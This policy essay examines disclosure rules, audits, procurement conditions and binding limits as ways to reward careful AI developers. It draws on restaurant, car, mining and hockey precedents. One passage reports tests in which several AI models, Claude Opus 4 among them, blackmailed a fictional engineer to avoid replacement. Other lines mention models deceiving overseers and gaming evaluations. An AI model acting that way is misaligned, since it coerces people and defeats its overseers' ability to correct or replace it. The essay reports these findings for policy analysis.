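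Insurers may be the easiest audience to reach with public safety records, since comparing risks is their job. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation gives a developer a competitive advantage, largely because it lowers exposure to lawsuits. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of governance can reduce liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. This evidence concerns nuclear operators, and no AI insurer's prices yet show the same effect.

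Published records could also help courts, because a rival's safety report may describe a precaution a judge would not otherwise know. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. The court compared the cost of a radio with the cost of the lost cargo. One careful developer's published practice could raise the legal standard for the others in the same way.

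### Why silence ought to look bad

In theory, governments should hardly need to force companies to publish. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, which they can prove at no cost. If none of them publishes, buyers treat each one as average, a 50. The best developer therefore publishes its 90. Buyers now know that the four silent developers average 40, so the one with 70 publishes too, which lowers the average of the rest to 30. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the developers with 50 and 30 have also published and buyers can infer that the one still silent has the lowest score.

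People are not suspicious enough when information is withheld. For *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a laboratory game in which one player saw a number and could reveal or hide it, and another player guessed it. Players with low numbers often hid them, and they benefited because the guessers did not lower their guesses enough. Since 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, have been free to choose whether an inspection will produce a letter grade. Many decline, and those that accept are not consistently the cleanest.

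Each AI developer runs its own safety tests and describes them in its own terms, so a buyer who reads two reports often cannot rank the companies. Buyers also cannot tell whether a developer is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. A developer can therefore avoid bad results by not testing for them, and the one that tests most thoroughly may seem the most dangerous.

Something like this happened to Anthropic in May 2025, when it disclosed that in a test, its model Claude Opus 4 had often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The headlines were about Claude. A month later, Anthropic ran a similar test on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and one model from OpenAI and one from xAI did so in 80%. Anyone who had relied on the companies' own safety reports in May would have thought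 Claude was unusually prone to blackmail.

Disclosure is most likely to help a careful company if someone outside the company does the testing, every competitor takes the same test, and the result is easy to read. Restaurant inspections come close to meeting these conditions.

### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

In December 1997, a month after a television station filmed dirty kitchens with hidden cameras, Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had already been visiting for years, so the main change was that customers could see the result. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection results with the tax records of 13,544 restaurants and with hospital admissions across California. It found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue had not depended on hygiene before the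 grades, but afterward getting an A rather than a B raised a restaurant's revenue by about 5%. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

The study became famous for the last number. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader could identify for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They had planned to build on the finding with a randomised trial in Seattle. But when they extended the hospital data from five years to 26, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, apparently caused mainly by a single egg ranch, had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began. Illness then fell across the region as the outbreak ended. In 1998, the first year of grading,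 reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the southern counties outside Los Angeles, none of which had changed its policy on grades, and found an "effect" of about the same size. In reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline relative to central and northern California, but agreed that it was not significant relative to the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. The critics have the stronger argument, because although restaurant chains could have spread better habits, it is hard to see why a spillover would be twice as large as the effect at its source.

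The reanalysis also weakens the finding that kitchens became cleaner, though it did not retest it. Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, and Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to rule out leniency. Without that evidence, nobody knows how much cleaner the kitchens became. *Fudging the Nudge*, Daniel Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, gives some reason to worry. Ho concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the grades to be reliable.

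The evidence that customers respond is stronger. Nobody has overturned the revenue finding, and *Digitizing Disclosure* reports a similar result from San Francisco. After the review site Yelp began to show the city's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A plain warning on the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive a second. So customers do use a simple grade they see when choosing, but the best-known evidence that this makes customers safer has not held up. A 5% effect on revenue may be enough to get a kitchen cleaned, but it would be far too small in the two-developer example.

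### Cars, mines and workplaces

Car buyers have had more safety information. The US government has published crash-test results for new cars since 1979 and star ratings since the 1994 model year. Both came from a frontal test at 35 miles an hour, when the legal standard required only 30. In a 1994 study for the government, Charles Kahane found that in fatal head-on collisions between a car with a good score and one with a poor score, the driver of the car with the good score was 20% to 25% less likely to die.

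Carmakers respond quickly to new safety tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private body funded by American car insurers, began to test crashes in which only a front corner of the car hits an obstacle. Most of the first cars tested did badly. By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those then earned the top rating, although some carmakers had strengthened mainly the side that the institute tested. No law required these changes, and it is hard to tell how much they came from buyers who read the ratings and how much from carmakers who feared that buyers might.

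Insurers funded those tests because they also pay for the crashes. No insurer yet loses enough money on AI accidents to justify funding a similar laboratory. This is one reason compulsory insurance and public ratings might work better together than alone.

American mining offers a cleaner test of what publicity adds. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The same records were already on a government website. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Hans Christensen and three co-authors compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to report. Safety citations and injuries each fell by somewhat more than a tenth, and labour productivity fell slightly. Share prices and mutual-fund holdings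 also reacted, which suggests that investors noticed the records once they appeared in financial reports. The law was prompted by an explosion that killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine in April 2010. The explosion may have frightened large listed owners more than small private ones, so publicity may not explain all of the improvement in safety. Still, adding already public records to financial reports seems to have made a difference. A similar rule for AI could reach Anthropic now that its shares are listed.

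Naming offenders has the largest effect. From 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a press release whenever a penalty passed a cut-off of roughly $40,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compares nearby workplaces' compliance after penalties just above and just below the cut-off. The penalized workplaces in the two groups were otherwise alike, so the press release was the main difference. After a release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Employers seem to have feared their own workers' reactions more than their customers'.

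This is encouraging for AI, because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily change employers. But the regulator named companies after its own inspectors had established the facts. If the local paper had named companies for what they reported themselves, they would soon have stopped reporting.

### What AI developers must publish now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law of this kind. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) summarises these risks as attacks with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime such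 as cyberattacks, and loss of control. Before releasing a frontier model, the developers must also publish a transparency report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report covers the model's intended uses, its risk assessments and their results, and the role of any outside evaluators.

Several leading companies were already publishing most of this information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers can comply by disclosing it in the "system cards" they issue with new models. The law therefore changes little for those companies and mainly affects competition by preventing rivals from staying silent. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a careful company's claims a little more believable.

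California keeps the most useful information confidential. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that these reports are exempt from public-records laws and that the office will publish only an annual summary without company names. Large developers must also send the office a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers made those summaries confidential as they amended the bill. They also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised about $81 billion when it went public.

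A customer can therefore read how each developer says it handles risk, but cannot find out from the state which developer had the most incidents. The state has a good reason to keep companies' incident reports confidential, since companies would report less if the reports were public. Publishing what outside auditors find instead would avoid part of this problem.

The law's supporters mostly had a different aim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) first outlined this approach. On this view, the disclosures are mainly for the government, and whether a careful developer wins more customers is secondary.

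Much of the law's effect still depends on decisions about how to apply it. Ziosi and colleagues list the open questions, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They say California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The study has unusually close ties to the organizations it concerns. One of its writers now works for Anthropic and another for the state office that receives the reports, and one of its advisers works for OpenAI.

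New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. It allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and requires large developers to file a separate disclosure with the state. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois lawmakers passed their bill, SB 315, in May 2026. The European Union has its own reporting rules for general-purpose models.

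Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that "mere transparency is insufficient", and California seems increasingly to agree. In November 2026 the state released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

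A federal bill would make the published record more trustworthy. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action since the House referred it to two committees that day. The bill followed Obernolte and Trahan's broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws.

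The most important addition is an annual audit. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would describe every material departure from the framework, and the developer would have 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to say what kind of material it had removed and why, and send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Summaries in the transparency reports would have to be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare companies' results.

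"Large" here means that, over three years, a company had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill would therefore cover a heavily funded company with few sales, which California's revenue test could miss.

An audit of this kind shows a customer whether the developer kept its promises, but a developer can pass easily by promising little. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and the audit's value would depend heavily on how strict those were. The developer would also choose and pay the auditor. The bill forbids linking the payment to the result, but an auditor may still worry that reporting bad news will lose it next year's contract. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, while lawmakers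 are still learning about their pitfalls.

The biggest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face a stricter requirement. They would need a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their precautions were adequate and report to the government at least every six months. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had assessed fell short and it had not given proper warning, so it would have a reason not to be lenient.

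Penalties could reach $1 million a day per violation, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year, which is a serious sum even for a frontier developer. But incident reports would remain confidential, and Congress and the president would get only anonymous totals.

The bill has two other weaknesses. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. One national format would help people compare companies, but California could no longer try stricter rules. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would let the Under Secretary raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build more dangerous models below the threshold, and the bill would not require them to publish anything about those models.

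### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have started to give outside evaluators access without waiting for Congress to act. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had embedded six evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

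Under these arrangements, an evaluator inside the company would know whether a test was hidden or never run, which outsiders cannot tell. METR's presence at both companies might also lead to comparisons of the two on the same terms. But the developers wrote the conditions and can presumably end the agreements, so an evaluator that embarrasses a developer risks losing access. A developer's request to delay publication could matter more than a redaction, because a warning published after a model's launch comes too late for the first buyers.

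Anthropic likened its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is less reassuring for advocates of public records, because American bank examiners' ratings are confidential and their influence comes from the regulator's power to give orders. METR has no such power over Anthropic, so its leverage comes mostly from publication.

### Ratings, and who acts on them

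Several groups have tried to turn these records into grades. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades between D and D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than humans.

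Raters do not always agree on the order. In July 2025 the index put Google DeepMind clearly ahead of Meta, with a C− against a D. The same month SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates risk management, gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. Both raters put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, so the ratings contain some information, but a buyer choosing between lower-ranked companies would get different advice from each. The ratings also rest mainly on what companies publish or tell the raters, whereas a crash-test laboratory buys the car and crashes it.

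Nobody appears to have shown that a customer, employee or investor chose one AI developer over another because of a published safety record. AI has no equivalent of the restaurant revenue study or the mining study. The evidence may be missing partly because the laws are new and the records are hard to compare, so its absence doesn't prove that people don't care. But anyone who expects disclosure to make careful developers win is relying on evidence from restaurants, cars, mines and workplaces.

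The nearest examples involve information other than published safety records. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, left in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. He had seen OpenAI from the inside and did not need a transparency report. Anthropic's shares rose in November 2026 after news of a delay.

One large buyer had the chance to react to a missing safety report. xAI released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without the report that its main American rivals usually publish, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI. Five days later the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The talks must have begun before the release, so the department may not have known that the report would be missing. xAI published a report in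 August, six weeks after the release, and people outside the company could see no sign that the delay had hurt it.

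## The case for rewarding safety in government contracts

The US Defense Department could have refused to sign its contract with xAI until the company published its safety report. A government decides what its own agencies buy, even though it cannot make private customers care about a missing report. Officials can often add a condition to a tender without waiting for a legislature or a court, and they can ask bidders for documents and tests that the public never sees.

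### Entry conditions and scoring rules

A buyer can favour careful suppliers through an entry condition or a scoring rule. An entry condition excludes any bidder that falls short of a minimum safety standard. A scoring rule converts each bidder's safety performance into points or a monetary value, so that a safer product can win at a higher price.

Suppose, for example, that two firms bid to rebuild a stretch of highway. Bid A is $10 million with 100 days of closed lanes, and bid B is $10.6 million with 60 days. On price alone, A wins. Now suppose the highway department adds $20,000 to each bid for every day of work, its estimate of what a day of disruption costs drivers.

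| | Price | Days | Cost of disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bid A** | $10.0 million | 100 | $2.0 million | $12.0 million |
| **Bid B** | $10.6 million | 60 | $1.2 million | $11.8 million |

The faster, more expensive bid, B, now wins by $200,000. It costs $600,000 more but takes 40 fewer days, so it wins whenever the department values a day at more than $15,000. Economists call this a scoring auction. The Oregon Department of Transportation uses the same formula, price plus days multiplied by the daily cost to road users. It then pays the winner a bonus for finishing early and penalises it for finishing late. Without a penalty, the firm behind bid B could take 100 days and keep the extra $600,000. A penalty of $20,000 a day would cost it $800,000 for that 40-day delay.

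A safety score could enter an AI tender in the same way. Suppose a health agency wants an AI system to manage patient records, and an outside evaluator scores each bidder's model out of 100 for safety. When comparing bids, the agency adds $200,000 to the price for every point below 100. A fast developer bids $50 million and scores 60, for a total of $58 million. A careful developer bids $54 million and scores 85, for a total of $57 million, and wins. Its 25 extra points cost the agency $4 million, so the careful developer wins whenever the agency values a point at more than $160,000.

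Choosing that value is the hard part. A highway department can estimate the cost of a day's delay from traffic counts and the value of drivers' time. Nobody has a comparable figure for a point of AI safety, which would depend on how far the point lowers the chance of an accident and how much harm the accident would do. Holding the winner to its promise is also harder. Anyone can count the days a road stays closed, but a developer may have trained its model to do well on the evaluator's tests without making it safer.

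With an entry condition, officials don't have to put a price on safety, and it suits dangers that no discount could justify. But like any fixed standard, it gives a bidder no reason to do better than the standard requires. If the highway department simply rejected any bid of more than 80 days, the firm behind bid B could take 20 days longer and still qualify. It would also have no qualified rival, so it could raise its price.

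### What public buyers have changed before

California's transport department awarded some highway contracts on price alone and others on price and completion time. Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, compared otherwise similar projects from 2003 to 2008. Contractors finished 30% to 40% faster when time counted, and the benefit to commuters exceeded the extra cost to the state. Lewis and Bajari also modeled how firms decide whether to bid and how much, and estimated that switching every contract to the most efficient version of the price-and-time rule would have produced a gain of $1.14 billion, nearly 22% of the contracts' total value.

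Officials did not choose the projects at random, and they may have used the scoring rule on roads that were easier to finish quickly. Even so, this is good evidence that suppliers respond when a buyer rewards something other than low cost. It is a weaker guide to AI, because a highway department buys the whole road, while an AI developer sells much the same model to governments, companies and the public. A closer comparison is a product that the government buys alongside everyone else.

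Cars are such a product. In 1964, the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 88-515*, which barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices prescribed by its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA). The GSA published its first standards on 30 June 1965, for 1967 models. The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024) lists all 17 items they covered, including seat-belt anchorages, padded dashboards, impact-absorbing steering wheels, and dual brakes.

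Carmakers strongly influenced the list. They argued for limiting it to optional devices they already sold, and the GSA let their engineers comment on the final draft until it had to go to the printers. Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* turned public attention to car design, complained that the agency had "watered down" its earlier version and largely endorsed existing levels of safety.

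People disagreed about whether private buyers benefited. In February 1966 Howard Pyle of the National Safety Council told a Senate hearing that the government's standards were prompting changes in all vehicles. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who chaired the hearing, flatly disagreed and suggested that carmakers had accepted some of the items only because Congress had summoned them to testify.

Later events did not settle the argument, because nobody could tell what the purchasing condition would have done alone. The purchasing law gave carmakers a year and 90 days after publication to comply, so the condition took effect in late September 1966. Less than three weeks earlier, President Lyndon Johnson had signed a law that set safety standards for every new car.

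The condition is still in force, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 40, §17102*. Some officials also saw it as a way to try out rules on the government's own fleet before imposing them on the whole market. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the GSA again set standards above the legal minimum for the cars it bought, with grades and labels. The transport department could then draw on the GSA's experience when it raised the minimum for everyone.

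Carmakers could also decline to sell. In early 1968 the government sought 3,177 sedans and received a bid from only one manufacturer, American Motors, instead of the usual three or four. In *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*, a trade-magazine column, Walberg (1968) blamed the cost of safety equipment together with a ten-year-old price cap of $1,500 a car. Dealers were paying more than $1,900 for cars of the size the government wanted. By then the law required safety equipment on all new cars, so the purchasing condition itself probably didn't drive bidders away. But sellers may turn down a small customer that asks for more than it will pay for, because they don't need its business.

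The best evidence that private buyers follow public ones comes from green buildings. In the 2000s some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually the LEED certificate of the nonprofit US Green Building Council, but asked nothing of private builders. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, matched 26 of these cities with 180 others of similar size and environmental tastes, judged by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses. In the cities with a purchasing rule, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings a year for certification, an increase of about 30%. In cities that had no rule but bordered one that did, the increase was 12%.

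Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock. Developers were reluctant to build green until architects and contractors knew the standard, but few of them wanted to learn it until there was work. City contracts guaranteed some work, and the number of accredited professionals grew by about 22% more in those cities than in cities without the rules. The effect was no larger where residents cared more about the environment, which counts against the simpler explanation that the rules just made people aware of the certificate.

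The 30% finding is less secure than it appears. When Simcoe and Toffel looked at how registrations changed after a city adopted its rule, the increase was no longer statistically significant in those cities, although it was in neighbouring ones. They also warn against applying the result where government buys only a small share of the product, where buyers gain little directly from the improvement, or where the standard is already mature. In their case, government accounted for 26% of spending on maintenance and repair construction, and certified buildings rented for 3% to 5% more.

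AI safety standards are not mature. Few outsiders can test a frontier model well, and steady government demand might support more evaluators, whom hospitals and banks could also hire. But nobody has found the equivalent of higher rents for a developer with a good safety record, and the government's share of the AI market is much smaller than 26%. Simcoe and Toffel point out that a sharp cut-off can lead suppliers to cluster just above it, including some that would otherwise have done better. A single pass mark for AI models could have the same effect.

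### The proposal to make safety reviews a condition of sale

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had raised fears about AI-assisted hacking, and the White House was reportedly planning to screen frontier models before their release. In a letter to President Trump on 11 May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed an entry condition for AI, recommending "conditioning federal contracts on having completed the established pre-deployment evaluation" and on "receiving a greenlight for release". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI, would help develop the tests.

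The review would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the previous 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects these thresholds to spare small companies, and prefers them to thresholds based on a model's characteristics, which could soon be out of date. Reviewers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. In its letter, the group suggests adding other dangers, such as models that deceive their overseers or copy themselves. It also asks for compulsory reporting to the government, and for a new office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties.

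Because the greenlight is for release, the condition would apparently cover the model the public receives as well as the one an agency buys. This would matter because a developer could otherwise take precautions only with a special government version, like those Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2025. The letter also asks for a public catalogue of methods and findings that would let people compare developers on each risk. Agencies could use it to build a scoring rule.

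*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) argues that compulsory government vetting would probably do little for security and would significantly harm innovation and competition. A condition only on government contracts would be milder, because a developer that found the review too slow or intrusive could still sell to everyone else. That option would also weaken the condition's effect on the developer's behaviour.

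Trump chose a weaker version. His executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, issued on 1 June (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026), asked developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation was asking for more than purchasing conditions. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) calls for binding federal safety standards that could never fall below a level already set. American car policy had also moved from purchasing conditions to binding standards between 1964 and 1966.

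### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

To prevent abuse, Americans for Responsible Innovation also asked in its May letter that an agency's reviewers not review a developer's models if the agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with that developer. The letter did not name a company, but the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court at the time.

Their dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a human, so at least one of the limits was partly a judgement about safety. In late February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon said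 it would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a concern that normally arises when an enemy could use a supplier to spy on or sabotage government systems. That night OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement had similar limits, but it accepted that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes.

The Pentagon mainly argued that the law and the elected government decide what the armed forces may do, and that a company selling them a tool should not have a veto. The law already restricts surveillance, and the department has its own policy on autonomous weapons. Commanders need to know before an operation that a system will do what they ask, without having to negotiate an exception with the supplier. The government also argued that Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its models was a security risk, because the military might come to depend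 on a system that the company could alter.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but weaker reasons for a label that also discourages defence contractors from using Anthropic's products. Any developer that updates its models can influence them, including the rivals the Pentagon kept buying from. The best counterargument is that Anthropic had already named uses it would object to, which gave the government more reason to expect trouble from it.

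The courts have reached different conclusions, partly because the Pentagon relied on two laws and Anthropic had to challenge them separately. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation, and in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. The California court ruled in August that the designation it had blocked was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation two to one, with the majority accepting the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic's lawsuits challenge the label, and the Pentagon could still choose another supplier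 if it lost.

Officials have also tried to turn the Pentagon's position into a general rule. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Draft GSA terms reported in March would have required the same of companies selling AI to civilian agencies. The GSA invited comments on the draft, and it is not clear whether the terms took effect.

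A requirement of this kind is also an entry condition, but it excludes developers that limit what customers may do with their models, however well they have tested those models. An agency could still demand thorough tests as well. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over limits on use, and a developer that tested its models for months but accepted any lawful use could have kept it. The dispute is therefore not evidence that officials dislike careful testing.

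It is better evidence that a government able to reward care can also punish it. In the two-developer example, if the government takes 10 away from a developer for a precaution that officials dislike, the threshold for a penalty on speed rises from 20 to 30. Developers also plan years ahead, and a purchasing rule that rests on an executive order may not last that long. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Trump to have Congress write the review into law because the next administration could easily reverse an order. A statute would be harder to reverse, but officials would still decide which developers had passed.

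### Whether the government is a large enough customer

The contracts at stake in the May proposal are small by the standards of frontier developers, though a report carried by the Miami Herald described them as "lucrative". Anthropic's public offering raised about 400 times the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements. The offering came less than two months after the appeals court ruled against the company, so whatever harm the designation did to Anthropic, it did not scare investors away.

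In the two-developer example, more than a quarter of the market has to insist on care, and even a very generous estimate of US government spending falls well short of that. The government spends somewhat more than $100 billion a year on all information technology. If it spent all of that on AI for five years, the total would be about $500 billion, or 7% of the $7 trillion that Goldman Sachs forecasts for all AI spending over such a period. If 7% of the market insisted on care, the fast developer's expected share of the prize would fall only from 80% to about 74%. Other governments could join in, but they would have to agree on what counts as careful.

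Even a small customer can get developers to take cheap precautions. A developer would pay $5 million for an outside evaluation if it needed one to win a $200 million contract. But the same contract might not make up for a long delay. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $580 million in six weeks, so the contract would not cover a six-week delay that lost it more than about a third of those sales. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, losing even 4% of six weeks' sales would outweigh the contract. Government contracts could therefore probably pay for testing, documentation and access for evaluators, but they are unlikely to persuade a leading developer to hold back a model for months, and their influence shrinks as developers grow.

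The government would have more influence if it also applied its conditions to its contractors, which employ about a fifth of American workers. Suppose those companies bought a fifth of all AI and had to choose developers that had passed a safety review. Adding the government's own purchases, generously estimated at 7%, would bring the total to 27% of the market, just over the quarter needed in the example. The real figure would be lower, because much of the market is outside the United States and few agencies could spend their whole technology budget on AI. Companies would also object to the government choosing their software for work unrelated to its contracts.

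## The case for one limit that binds every developer

A leading developer that holds back a model for months can lose far more than a government contract would bring in, and much of that money goes to rivals that did not wait. If every developer had to wait equally long, none would gain on the others, and nobody would need to compensate the careful ones for falling behind. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the logic of such rules in 1973, with ice hockey as his first example.

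### Hockey players and their helmets

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with a *Newsweek* report from October 1969, shortly after a blow from a stick fractured the skull of Ted Green, a Boston player. Few professionals wore helmets. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity, but many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't because the other players didn't. He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

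A league rule requiring helmets removes some of the reasons players have for not wearing them, but not all. A helmet that makes one player slightly slower to see the puck helps his opponents, but if helmets slow everyone equally, nobody's chance of winning changes. Ridicule also stops when everyone looks the same. But a vain player is just as unhappy in a compulsory helmet as in a voluntary one. In general, a common rule removes the disadvantages of taking care that come from falling behind others, but not those a competitor would face even with no rivals.

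In the two-developer example, the only disadvantage of being careful is falling behind the other developer. A rule that makes both developers careful raises each one's payoff from 30 to 50, and the government pays only for enforcement. To get the same result with rewards alone, the government would have to pay each developer more than 20.

Now suppose that care also costs a developer 25 whatever its rival does, because expensive data centres earn less while a model waits for release. Each developer then gets 25 if both are careful and 30 if both race, so both would oppose the rule. The rule could still be worth having if each fast choice causes 40 in harm to outsiders, because racing would then gain the two developers only 10 between them while causing 80 in harm. Whether companies support a limit is therefore a poor guide to whether the public should want it.

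Schelling also asked how many people, *k*, must hold back before those who do are better off than if everyone raced. Suppose five developers compete for the prize of 100. A fast developer is still four times as likely to win as a careful one, and each fast choice causes accident losses of 3 for every developer. If all five race, each expects 5. If three are careful, each of the three expects about 3, which is less than if all five had raced. If four are careful, each of them expects 9.5, so *k* is four. A pact among four developers would therefore help all its members even if the fifth ignored it. But the fifth would expect 47, and every member would rather be in its place, so the pact would need a way to enforce its terms.

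The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in August 1979, but only for players who signed their first contract after 1 June that year. Veterans could sign a waiver and play without one. The last to do so, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997.

About 70% of players already wore helmets when the rule arrived, which a strict prisoner's dilemma would not predict. Many young players had got used to helmets in amateur leagues that required them, and as helmets became common, players had less ridicule to fear. The rule therefore completed a change that was well under way. Because the waiver exempted veterans, the league never found out whether they would have minded the rule. Exempting them did little harm, since they were going to retire anyway, but a similar exemption in AI would leave out the established companies, whose speed matters most. Violations are also harder to spot in AI, because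 developers train their models out of sight, while a referee can easily see that a player has no helmet.

### Formula One's limits on development

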